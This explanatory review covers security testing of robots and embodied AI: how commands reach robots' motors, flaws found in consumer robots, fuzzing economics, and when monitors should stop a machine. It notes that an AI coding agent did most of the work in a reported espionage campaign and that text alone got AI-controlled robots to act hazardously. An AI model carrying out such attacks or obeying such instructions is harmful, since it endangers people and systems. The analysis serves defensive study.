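# Security testing of robots and embodied AI: tools, false alarms and physical risk

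## Robots, their attackers and the two kinds of error

Embodied AI systems are machines, such as robots, drones and driverless cars, whose software senses the surroundings and moves physical parts. Security testers try to make these machines misbehave before an attacker does. Their classic method is the penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its flaws. They also use fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program large numbers of varied inputs and records the failures. In the past few years, they have also started using AI security agents, which are language models that plan and carry out tests, attacks or defences over many steps with the help of tools.

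The agents have revived an old worry that attack is easier than defence. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) describe a "stark asymmetry" in which AI has given almost anyone the skills to attack, while defences lag behind. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company that develops the agent they tested with, so they have a commercial interest in the claim. But many other people share the worry, usually on the grounds that attackers can search with little effort and fail often, whereas every error by a defender matters, since a false alarm halts the machine and a missed attack can hurt someone. How much of this is true depends on how robots work, who can reach their parts, and what happens when they stop.

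### One command, from the phone to the motor

In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid already on sale, and mapped how commands reach it. The G1's system consists of cloud servers, a phone app with other outside interfaces, and the robot itself, which contains two computers. When an owner uses a phone to send the robot across a room, the command can travel over Bluetooth or over a live data channel of the kind used for video calls, which the cloud servers help set up. The servers also receive status reports and send out software updates.

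Other robots are connected differently. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and their co-authors describe a lawnmower with Wi-Fi and a separate cellular modem, which lets it reach the internet without going through a home firewall. They also describe a window-cleaning robot that has only Bluetooth and reaches the cloud through the owner's phone. A third robot is an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the wearer walk. Its main board receives Bluetooth commands and sends them along an internal cable to two motor controllers.

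Once inside the G1, the command enters the middleware, the software that carries data between programs. ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2) is a free set of libraries and tools for building a robot's behaviour from many small programs called nodes. It passes messages between nodes, on one computer or across several, and supplies drivers for sensors and motors. In his doctoral thesis, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) calls robots "networks of networks" because sensors constantly send messages to computers, which send messages to motors.

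Software then has to turn an instruction such as "go to the door" into a path. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) splits this work into perception, planning and control. Perception software builds a map of obstacles from cameras, laser scanners and position sensors. Planning software draws a line of waypoints through the map, and control software converts the waypoints into motor signals. A newer design replaces much of this chain with a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. This makes the robot more flexible, but engineers may no longer have a list of waypoints to inspect.

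The last program in the line drives the motors. On the G1, this is the main motion controller, helped by a program that estimates the robot's posture. Mayoral-Vilches found that the motion controller used about one and a half processor cores, more than any other program, which is unsurprising because the robot must keep correcting its balance.

Factory robots have one more path, a safety circuit that bypasses everything above. It takes signals from stop buttons and scanners and can halt the arm whatever the control program is doing. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, from the American workplace-safety agency OSHA, defines a limiting device as one that stops all robot motion independently of the control program. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot cell to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez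 (2026) wants the same separation for robots that run on language models, with a physical emergency brake and zones around people that the arms cannot enter.

An attacker can try any of these parts, and a tester can examine each of them, though not always with the same freedom.

| Part | Where an attacker can enter | Where a test can look |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app | Secrets left in the app's code, or a stolen owner account | The app's code and network traffic |
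| Cloud service and fleet console | Stolen or shared login credentials, weak checks on who owns which robot | Server interfaces, as far as the maker permits |
| Update channel | A forged or altered update | The robot's check of the update's signature |
| Wireless link | A stranger's device within radio range | Authentication, encryption, resistance to repeated messages |
| Middleware | False messages from another program or device on the network | Message permissions, and fuzzing of the code that reads messages |
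| Sensors, planner or VLA model | Misleading objects, signals, text or speech | Behaviour in simulation or on a laboratory robot |
| Motor controller | Unsafe commands or settings, or physical access to the board | Limits on accepted values, the controller's own software |
| Safety circuit | Tampering with inputs, settings or wiring | Stopping performance while the main computer misbehaves |

The robot itself may be the least attractive target. Juraj Janosik of the security firm ESET, interviewed for Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot*, expects attackers to go for credentials, fleet consoles, cloud services and update channels, because these reach many machines at once. He too speaks for a company that sells protection, but an attacker who controls a console that updates a thousand robots could clearly use it to harm all of them.

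Testers who buy a robot do not own the maker's servers, which limits what they can test. Criminals can ignore that limit. In the consumer-robot tests, human operators stepped in when the agent's work spread to the vendors' cloud systems. In the exoskeleton test, the team found database credentials but did not try them on the live database.

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 89 studies bearing on humanoid security and sorted 39 known attacks into seven layers, from the robot's physical body up to the social interface people use to deal with it. They found that problems were concentrated at the boundaries between layers, such as where a sensor's analogue signal becomes digital data. Only a few of the studies followed an attack across more than one layer, although an attack that starts in an app and ends in a motor has to cross several.

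### From software flaw to injury

Robot makers have tested for safety for decades, and people in the industry often mistake this for security, a confusion Mayoral-Vilches complains about in his thesis. Safety work, as engineers commonly understand it, guards against accidents and malfunctions, while security work guards against malicious people. For a tester, the difference is who chooses the inputs. A safety engineer checks what happens when a sensor fails or a worker walks into the robot's work cell. A security tester plays an adversary who looks for the worst possible input and sends it.

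Testing for random failures cannot replace testing for attacks. Doosan Robotics, in *Safety-rated Stop Function*, gives the emergency stop on its arms a probability of dangerous failure of 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about one failure in 35 million hours. That is a good rate for parts that wear out at random, but it doesn't apply when an attacker has found a way to disable the stop, because he can make it fail whenever he likes.

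A flaw can injure someone only if the attacker's message gets in, the robot acts on it, no independent limit blocks the movement, and a person is within reach. The window cleaner comes close to meeting these conditions. It clings to the glass by suction, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that its Bluetooth link accepted motor commands without authentication. They conclude that an attacker within range, up to about 70 metres according to the radio module's data sheet, could switch off the suction while the robot hangs on a window. They demonstrated motor commands but report no fall. The exoskeleton also lacks authentication, so a stranger's device can send motor commands to a machine strapped to someone's legs.

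An attacker does not always need to break into a robot to make it do harm. Barez reports that he and his colleagues got a range of AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things using only text, with no hardware hacking. In such a case, the wireless link and the middleware may work as designed, and the harmful instruction arrives through the robot's normal input.

European law now treats security as part of machine safety. The machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), lists "protection against corruption" among its essential health and safety requirements, alongside ergonomics and stopping. As of 2025, however, Surve and colleagues knew of no major public attack on a humanoid robot.

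### Errors in testing and errors in operation

People who argue about attack and defence tend to use "false positive" for two different events, one during security testing and the other while a robot is operating.

In testing, a false finding is a reported flaw that does not exist or that nobody can exploit, and a missed flaw is a real one that the test did not find. In operation, a false alarm is a warning or a stop when there was no attack or danger, and a missed attack is one that the defence did not flag. The examples below are invented but closely resemble real machines.

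| | Reported, but not there | There, but not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | False finding: a tester reads an exoskeleton's code and reports that a bad value could reverse a motor, but the motor controller rejects such values. | Missed flaw: a tester examines a lawnmower's Wi-Fi and never its cellular modem, which has an open service. |
| Operation | False alarm: a monitor flags a scheduled software update as an intrusion and halts a warehouse robot in the middle of an aisle. | Missed attack: a stranger's phone turns off a window cleaner's suction and no monitor reacts. |

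A false finding during testing wastes an engineer's afternoon, while a false alarm from a monitor stops a machine that somebody was using or wearing. A flaw that testers miss this year can let in an attack that the monitor misses next year, but a team can get much better at either testing or monitoring without improving the other.

Some findings are hard to classify as real flaws or false alarms. Of the 12 flaws that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list for the exoskeleton, two come only from reading the app's code and were not confirmed by a working attack. In the window-cleaner test, the cloud platform once returned data about another company's air conditioner, but the team could not reproduce this. It might be a real flaw that depends on server load, or it might be nothing. Automated tests face a more severe form of this difficulty because they need an oracle, a rule for deciding whether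 a run has failed. A stricter oracle misses fewer real dangers but reports more harmless wobbles as failures.

Missed flaws and missed attacks are also harder to count than false alarms. An engineer can recheck a reported flaw, and an operator can usually look around and see that nothing was wrong when the robot stopped. Counting the misses requires a second test, a set of flaws planted in advance, or an accident. The share of alarms that are false depends on the base rate, which is how often the thing to be detected occurs among all the cases examined. The rarer attacks are, the larger that share will be.

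### Stopping, and machines that cannot simply stop

When a defence raises an alarm, the obvious response is to stop the machine. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a switch, while protective equipment, such as a scanner that detects someone in the work area, triggers a protective stop. The summary of the international standard for factory robots in iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* lists both separately from the normal stop. According to *Robot stopping functions*, a chapter of an ABB safety manual, the emergency stop supplements safeguards and never replaces them.

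How the robot comes to rest is a separate choice. Universal Robots, in its *Glossary*, describes three categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the arm brakes along its path, and cuts it when the arm stands still.
- Category 2 is also a controlled stop, but leaves the power available.

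Doosan Robotics offers equivalents of all three for a protective stop and only the two that end without power for an emergency stop.

Cutting the power works because a factory arm has a convenient safe state, a condition in which it endangers no one. With its brakes on and its motors off, an arm bolted to the floor mostly stays still. But OSHA warns that a loss of hydraulic pressure can drop an arm on a worker, and a gripper that opens when the power fails will drop its load.

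A robot that isn't bolted to the floor cannot always stop safely by shutting off its motors. A drone that does this in flight falls. It has to hover or land instead, and both require power, working sensors and a clear patch of ground.

A balancing humanoid can fall when it is stopped. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) point out that braked, unpowered joints are a conventional safe state for fixed arms, but that a humanoid's locked pose must be assumed to be unstable. The average model in the report weighs 66 kilograms and stands 163 centimetres tall, so it could badly injure a small child if it fell on one. Most safety standards require that "No new hazards shall be introduced during a stop." But a humanoid in mid-stride may have to step or swing an arm to reach a stable pose, and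 those movements can hit someone. *Beyond the Collision*, an article in the engineering trade publication Machine Design, adds that the fall can be worse than the hazard that prompted the stop. The international safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in June 2026.

Stopping an exoskeleton can endanger its wearer. If the motors go slack while the wearer is climbing stairs, the wearer's legs must suddenly do all the work, and if the joints lock, the wearer cannot finish the step. Which is worse depends on the wearer, the stair and the moment, and a monitor that has just flagged a suspicious message has little information about any of them. The window-cleaning robot stops safely by staying still with its suction running. Cutting all power would make it fall, as an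 attacker might intend, unless the owner has attached a tether.

An attacker can target machines like these by giving them a false reason to stop. This is one reason to use a degraded mode, in which the machine keeps operating under tighter limits on speed, force or area. Factories already do something similar when a worker teaches an arm its task by hand, since OSHA's guidance keeps the arm's speed below 250 millimetres per second. Janosik, in Computer Weekly, recommends switching to a safer operating state whenever cameras, laser scanners and radar give conflicting readings. A degraded mode makes false alarms less disruptive, but during a real attack it leaves the attacker with a machine that still moves, though more slowly.

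### The claim as six premises

The claim that attackers have the better of it bundles several statements, and some could be true while others are false. Written out separately, they are:

1. Attempts are cheap. An attacker can run a probabilistic search, meaning many varied attempts that each have some chance of success, for little money, time or skill. The price of a search depends on whether each attempt needs a real robot or only a copy of its software.
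2. Failed attempts cost the attacker little. A failure does not break his equipment, reveal who he is, or prompt the maker to close the gap he was working on.
3. One success is enough. A single working attack gets the attacker what he wants, on one robot or on a whole fleet, without his having to repeat it under changed conditions.
4. The defender must cover every machine all the time, including old models, robots in private homes, and the cloud services behind them.
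5. The defender pays for both kinds of error. A false alarm costs lost work or the dangers of a stop, and a missed attack costs damage or injury.
6. Missed attacks cost more than false alarms. This premise compares the price of one error with the price of the other, and a robot that falls over when it stops can make the comparison close.

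## Theory: what it costs to search for a flaw

### Why attackers can live with mistakes

The simplest argument that AI favours attackers starts from the fact that language models are unreliable. An attacker can ask a model for twenty ways into a robot's phone app, discard the nineteen that fail and use the one that works. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* makes this case at length, and treats the variation between a model's answers to the same question as a search that takes the attacker no extra effort. One of its examples is an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators pointed Anthropic's own coding agent at roughly thirty organisations and let it do 80 to 90% of the work. They could tolerate the agent sometimes inventing login credentials or reporting public information as a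 stolen secret.

A defender who lets the same kind of model respond to attacks has more to lose from its mistakes than an attacker does. *The AI Efficacy Asymmetry Problem* (Donoso, 2026) argues that an 80% success rate is great for an attacker, who loses only the price of the tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill for) when an attempt fails. The same rate is risky for a defender whose agent can cut a vital server off the network. Donoso is an executive at a security company, but Hoffman (2021) made the same point in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, before AI agents were common, noting that attackers often need a tool to work only once.

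These arguments, though, compare an attacker who is searching for flaws with a defender who is running a live system. A manufacturer that uses an AI security agent to test its own robots can also throw away nineteen bad answers, as long as it pays an engineer to check them. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* counts triage, filing and fixing among the costs of fuzzing, along with machines and electricity. Attackers and defenders can both tolerate errors while searching, but defenders lose that tolerance when a model's output can stop a machine.

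### The repeated-attempts formula

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 2%, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 98% chance of at least one success, because the chance that they all fail is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. On average he needs 50 attempts, which cost five dollars at ten cents each, so a tool that usually fails can still be useful to him. At p = 0.2%, 200 attempts give him only about a one-in-three chance of at least one success, and he needs 2,000 to get back to 98%.

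The formula overstates the attacker's chances because it assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose half of all robot models have a flaw that the tool finds in 4% of attempts, and the other half have none that it can find. The average success rate per attempt is still 2%, but 200 attempts on one model now succeed only about half the time, because more attempts don't help if the tool can't find a flaw in that model. A language model that gets a robot's protocol wrong once will probably get it wrong again, so real searches may be closer to this example than to independent attempts. An attacker who doesn't care which robot he breaks into can move on to a different model.

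He also has to recognise a success. A crash or an open login is easy to see, but if the tool reports success every time, he has to check each result, and each attempt then takes as much effort as the check.

The same formula also applies to a defender's mistakes. A monitor that wrongly stops a machine in 2% of its independent decisions has about a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 200 decisions, and the defender cannot discard that false stop.

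### One attacker against ten million hours

*Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, imagines an attacker and a defender searching the same large product for flaws. The product has a million flaws, each of which turns up on average once per billion hours of testing. Paddy, who wants to break into an army computer, has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

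Paddy tests for 1,000 hours a year, which is enough to find about one of the million flaws. Brian finds about 10,000 in the same year, or 1% of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's flaw is about 1%. (Anderson printed 100,000 flaws and 10%, ten times what his own inputs give, which makes his argument look weaker than it is.) After ten years, Paddy has found about ten flaws, and Brian still has less than a 10% chance of having found any particular one. To have an even chance of finding just Paddy's first flaw, Brian would need about 690 million hours of testing, or 69 years at his present rate.

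Brian does 10,000 times as much work as Paddy and still loses, because Paddy can use any flaw, while Brian has to find the particular one that Paddy found. *The Mathematics of Obscurity* (Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch, 2010) starts its model from the same premise, that attackers need one error and defenders must find them all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) repeats this premise in a discussion of AI.

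Anderson considered ways to reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the flaws matter for security, Paddy needs 100 volunteers or a black market to trade in, which slows him down but doesn't stop him. If half of the serious flaws are of one type, a new compiler might remove that half at once. The maker could also keep the security-critical part small enough for testers to find every flaw in it. Anderson thought this commercially unlikely for operating systems, but factory robots have something close to it in their separate safety circuits.

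Anderson's result applies only to products that are "at all large and complex". If a simple robot has ten flaws that each take 1,000 hours to find on average, a maker who tests for 10,000 hours will almost certainly find all ten. The Unitree G1 humanoid may well be complex enough for the result to apply. But the window cleaner's open Bluetooth link was hardly one flaw among a million, and its maker could have found it by testing for it.

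### Old flaws are cheap to find and new ones are expensive

In Anderson's model all flaws are equally hard to find, but real flaws vary in difficulty, which helps a defender who searches first. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs with two popular tools. They found that getting the same flaws in half the time requires twice as many machines, but getting more flaws in the same time requires exponentially more machines, perhaps twice as many for each new flaw.

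The repeated-attempts formula explains both results. If one random input triggers flaw i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is the sum of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all the flaws. In most programs, a few flaws are easy to trigger and many are very hard. If the first has a probability of one half and each later one is half as likely as the one before, the first flaw takes about two inputs on average, the tenth about a thousand and the twentieth about a million. Each doubling of the inputs then finds roughly one more flaw. Repeating an old search is much easier than finding new flaws, since 512 machines can, in principle, do in under a minute what one machine does in almost six hours.

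Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines, rents a hundred times as many for a month, and finds and fixes five more critical flaws. An attacker with the same tool would then need 250 million machines, a hundred times as many as Google used, to find at most five new ones. They also say that an attacker with only twice Google's 2.5 million machines would have a chance of about 15% or less of finding one. That seems too low. If a hundredfold increase, which is between six and seven doublings, yields five flaws, one doubling should yield about three-quarters of a flaw on average. Even so, no ordinary criminal can double Google's machines. Finding a new flaw in a product that its maker has searched thoroughly therefore takes a great deal of computing, even though each attempt takes little.

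The same result favours the attacker when nobody has searched a product for flaws, because the easy ones are all still there and finding them takes little equipment. It also means that a maker can remove most of what a casual attacker would find by doing even a modest amount of fuzzing. Removing the last flaw still requires the same exponential increase in effort from the maker as from anyone else.

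Böhme and Falk estimated these results from records of real fuzzing runs, without running hundreds of machines. They divided the recorded times as if every machine instantly shared its discoveries with the others. In their preliminary trials, 32 fuzzers that didn't share discoveries scaled much worse, so finding new flaws probably takes more machines than they estimated.

The bigger caveat is that both sides in the Google story use the same tool. Practitioners who discussed the work with Böhme and Falk pointed out that a better fuzzer, such as one that knows the grammar of the program's inputs, can make the search orders of magnitude more efficient. A defender's head start therefore lasts only until somebody has a better tool. An attacker with a new AI agent might quickly reach flaws that would have taken the maker's old fuzzer a million machines. According to AISLE's *The Economics of Security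 Vulnerabilities*, every better tool exposes more flaws that are harder to find, and the supply is nowhere near running out. AISLE is a vendor with an interest in this view, but that view explains why years of automated testing did not find every flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

### Do two searchers find the same flaws?

If attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, defenders can thwart attackers by finding those flaws first. In Anderson's model, the overlap after a year is 1%. The overlap should be far higher if some flaws are much easier to find than others, because both sides will find the easy ones.

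Maintainers of free software have begun to see this overlap in reports from researchers who use language models. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, wrote that several independent groups were reporting the same flaw during the embargo, the period in which maintainers prepare a fix in secret. Bagnall (2026), in the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that the file-sharing project Samba receives more than one report for "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws. Another contributor to the discussion had sent about a dozen reports to one major project and heard of no duplicates. Both accounts are weak evidence, and neither includes attackers, who don't file reports. Still, a third is far more than 1%, and if defenders using these models keep finding the same flaws, attackers using them will probably find those flaws too.

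Flaws may also come in clusters, so that finding one leads to others. In *Software Security Growth Modeling*, Ozment (2005) fitted seven statistical models to 54 months of flaws in the operating system OpenBSD. The models passed his tests only when he left out flaws that depended on others. Anderson's later paper cites work on flaw databases that supports treating flaws as independent, so the older evidence is mixed. But Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* also gives an example of a cluster. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for some 20 years, and few outsiders had studied them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

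Clusters can also help defenders, if one repair removes a whole family. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) calculate how much in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. Suppose an AI system is open to 1,000 attacks and each round of testing tries one at random. If each repair blocks only the attack just tried, their formula gives an average of about 7,500 rounds to block them all. If the attacks fall into ten families of 100 and one repair blocks a family, the average drops to about 29. This requires that each repair cover its whole family and that later updates not undo it. If the maker keeps adding features that open up new attacks, some attacks may always remain unblocked, even if testers eventually block each one.

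### What defenders have that attackers lack

The essay on noisy AI ends more hopefully than it begins, with the advantages defenders have. They own the telemetry (measurements and logs from running machines), know what their systems are supposed to do, and control the points where a command can be blocked. They can check a model's suggestion against the facts, try it on a few machines first, and undo it if it goes wrong.

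A robot maker also has the source code and design files, but how much these help depends on how many outsiders are testing. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, Anderson shows that, under ideal conditions, publishing the source code helps attackers and defenders equally. He adds that when tens of thousands of outsiders test a commercial product, their effort soon outweighs whatever the maker's staff achieved with the code. Few robots have that many outside testers, so a robot maker's advantage may last longer. But he also notes that evaluators paid by a vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than people who want to break the product.

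The defender's greatest power is to repair every copy of a product. Majumdar and Chavan treat the search as a race in which the attacker's chance of winning is his rate of discovery divided by the combined rates of both sides. If the two rates are equal, he wins half the time. Winning pays him only until the defender repairs the damage, and he has to pay for his search whether he wins or not. In the model he gives up altogether once

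m × μ ≥ v × r / c

where m is the defender's rate of discovery, μ the rate of repair after a break-in, v the attacker's gain per unit of time, r the rate of discovery that each unit of his effort buys, and c the price of that unit. So a defender can deter him by finding flaws sooner, by repairing break-ins faster, or by a mixture of both. If the product m × μ reaches only a quarter of the threshold, the attacker still breaks in half the time. Majumdar and Chavan also find that deterrence can cost the defender more than the break-ins would, in which case it is rational to accept some of them. Their model has no data from real attackers behind it, but it does show why the price of a single attempt can't settle who has the advantage.

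AI can speed up both attackers and defenders and still change the balance between them. In a numerical example in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), AI speeds up patching so much that the defender's discovery of flaws becomes the bottleneck, and the number of exploits goes from finite to growing without limit. A robot maker gains little from being able to update its whole fleet overnight if it learns of the flaw a year late.

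So far, the flaws found with AI have not led to a matching rise in attacks. According to CyberScoop (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. But defenders have less time to respond. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports from the same data that the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80. Patches often take longer. Anderson cites a study of IBM mainframes in which IBM fixed flaws the eighth time customers reported them, and he notes that customers may sensibly put off an update that could stop a critical system. Owners of walking robots have even more reason to delay updates.

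### Attacks that need several steps

The saying that an attacker needs only one flaw is true only if that flaw alone gets him to his goal. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor argues that defenders win when breaking in costs more than it earns. They can separate the parts of a system so that an attacker has to chain several flaws together, and they can watch for him at each step.

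Suppose an attack takes six steps and the defender independently detects each with a probability of 30%. The attacker stays undetected through all six with a probability of 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so a detector that misses 70% of individual steps still catches about 88% of these attacks. The repeated-attempts formula applies here to the defender, who has six chances to detect the attack and needs only one success.

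The attacker can start again after being detected. If nobody reacts to the alarms, the chance that at least one of 20 campaigns goes entirely unseen is about 92%. But he would set off alarms in 17 or 18 of them, and a defender who acts on even a few could close the route or identify him. The calculation also assumes that detections are independent. If one blind spot hides all six steps, the attacker's chance of staying unseen is 70%, the same as for a single step.

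Robots vary greatly in how many steps an attack takes, and so in how many chances there are to detect it. An attacker who uses a stolen password to enter a fleet console, then reaches the motors through an update, passes several points where someone could be watching. Sending a motor command to the window-cleaning robot over Bluetooth takes only one step, and if the robot has no monitor, the attack always goes undetected.

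### When the search needs a robot

All this theory concerns ordinary software and AI systems without bodies, where an attempt costs almost nothing. Attempts on a robot can cost considerably more. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attempt costs $5 in computing and labour and succeeds 2% of the time. On a copy of the software, the first success costs $250 on average. Now suppose that each attempt needs a real robot, which costs $10,000, and that one attempt in 50 breaks it beyond repair. The attacker has to buy the first robot and then spend an average of $205 per attempt, including $200 for breakage. The first success then costs about $20,000 on average.

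Testing a robot also takes longer than testing a program. If somebody needs ten minutes to put the robot back on its feet and reset the room, 200 attempts take more than 33 hours, whereas copies of a program can run side by side. Measuring how often a very rare failure happens takes even more runs than causing it once. The robot's maker is less affected, since it has spare machines and probably a simulator. Independent researchers who want to warn the public face the same expense and delay as an attacker.

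Often, however, only the last part of the search requires a physical robot. An attacker can look for flaws in an app, a server or a message format without running the robot, and Anderson observes that people can often reverse engineer hardware with surprisingly little effort. Buying one robot may therefore give the attacker the software needed for thousands of cheap attempts. The attacker must use the robot itself to test whether a command makes a humanoid fall over, or whether a misleading sign fools its camera under real light. Tests of robots by AI agents have measured the hours and prices for some of this work.

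Finding an attack and using it also take separate effort. An attacker can fail 200 times in his own workshop without anyone noticing. But if the attack works only 2% of the time on the victim's robot, he will probably fail many times in front of the victim, who may see the robot twitch and pull out the battery. A failed attempt may also knock the robot over and end the attack. To attack the window-cleaning robot, he must also travel to within Bluetooth range of each victim's machine.

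An expensive search is worthwhile because robots of the same model run much the same software. Spread over 1,000 robots, the $20,000 search costs $20 per robot. If the flaw is in a cloud service or an update channel, the attacker may be able to reach all of them remotely. With a Bluetooth flaw, he doesn't have to repeat the search, but he still has to get within range of each robot. The maker can also send one repair to the whole fleet, provided that the flaw is in software and the robots still receive updates. Keeping a robot off the internet makes it safer from attacks through the cloud, but also prevents it from receiving the repair for the Bluetooth flaw.

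## Theory: when a robot should stop on a suspicion

Suppose the monitor on a warehouse robot detects an odd motor command. The cause is probably a software glitch, but it could be an attack, and the monitor must either stop the robot or let it continue. Decision theory has a simple rule for how probable an attack must be before the monitor should stop the robot.

### The stopping threshold

Let p be the probability that an attack is under way, given everything the monitor has seen. Let C_FP be the cost of a needless stop (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed attack (a false negative). A stop is needless with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

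p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a version of this threshold for any program that sorts cases into two classes. He points out that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

If a needless stop costs $500 and a missed attack costs $5 million, the threshold for stopping is an attack probability of about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The monitor should therefore stop the robot even when there is a 99.9% chance that nothing is wrong.

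Suppose the robot is a humanoid that may fall on someone when it stops. If each stop has a 2% chance of causing a $5 million injury, the expected harm per stop is $100,000, and the threshold for stopping rises to about 2%. A suspicion strong enough to justify stopping a wheeled robot at once may therefore be far too weak to justify stopping a humanoid.

### What the rule assumes

A justified stop also causes losses, which the formula leaves out. Elkan criticises a well-known practice dataset on bank loans for a similar mistake. Its cost table includes a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same after either refusal. A robot that stops loses the same hour of work, and falls just as hard, whether or not the alarm was right.

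If every stop causes a loss of S, a missed attack causes a loss of M, and stopping prevents all of the attack's harm, the monitor should stop the robot when p > S/M. In both examples above, this gives almost the same threshold as before. But when stopping is about as dangerous as the attack, the simple formula puts the threshold at 50%, while the corrected one puts it at 100%, so there is never a reason to stop. Stopping an exoskeleton when its wearer is halfway up a flight of stairs might come close to this case.

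The rule also assumes that stopping prevents all of the harm. If stopping prevents only half, the corrected threshold doubles. The rule further assumes that the monitor's probabilities are accurate, but many programs produce poor ones. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple and popular type of classifier, tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, even though it usually ranks cases in the right order. He recommends finding the threshold by testing the classifier on data. Robot makers would need recorded attacks for that test, and few have many of them.

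### 28.8 million decisions a day

Even with a threshold as low as 0.01%, a strong warning sign may not justify stopping the robot, because attacks are so rare that their probability can still be far below the threshold.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson uses a medical test to introduce the problem. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick.

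He then applies the same arithmetic to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms will be correct. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only 2% will be. Catching more intrusions helps far less than reducing false alarms. At the lower false-alarm rate, a detector can miss 30% of intrusions and 58% of its alarms are still correct.

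Robots produce many more decisions and probably far fewer attacks. If 1,000 robots work eight hours a day, and each has a monitor that decides once a second whether to stop it, the monitors make 28.8 million decisions a day. If one in 10,000 of those decisions wrongly stops a robot, the fleet has 2,880 needless stops a day, or almost three per robot.

Suppose the fleet suffers one $5 million attack a year, the attack shows up in a single decision, and the monitors always catch it. The monitors then save $5 million a year, which covers 10,000 needless stops at $500 each. The fleet makes about 10.5 billion decisions a year, so the savings exceed the cost of false alarms only if fewer than about one decision in a million triggers one.

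| False alarms per decision | Needless stops in the fleet | Yearly cost at $500 each | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,880 a day | $526 million | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 29 a day | $5.3 million | about 1 in 10,500 |
| 1 in 100 million | 2 a week | $53,000 | about 1 in 106 |

This fits with the low stopping threshold, which applies to the probability of an attack after an alarm, whereas the false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when there is no attack. Before the monitor sees anything unusual, the probability of an attack is about one in 10 billion, so the evidence has to raise it about a millionfold to reach the 0.01% threshold. At one false alarm per million decisions, about one alarm in 10,500 is real, which is roughly at the threshold. At one per 10,000 decisions, only about one alarm in a million is real, a hundred times too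 few to justify stopping.

A monitor's own figures can hide this. If engineers train it on data in which half the cases are attacks, it may report a 99% probability of attack for a command that is 99 times as common in attacks as in normal work. Elkan gives a formula for correcting that probability when the base rate changes. In this fleet, the corrected probability is about one in 100 million.

So even if a missed attack costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm, a year's false alarms can together cost 100 times as much as the year's one attack. If each needless stop does $100,000 of harm, the fleet can afford only 50 a year, or one in about 210 million decisions. Only trials can show how close real monitors come to such rates.

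The rates also depend on how often the monitor decides. If it decided once a minute, it could raise one false alarm in about 17,500 decisions and still produce the same number of false alarms a year, but an attacker would have up to a minute to use the robot before the monitor reacted. Customers can't work out how often a robot will stop by mistake from an advertised false-alarm rate unless the maker also gives the number of decisions per hour.

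### Waiting for more evidence

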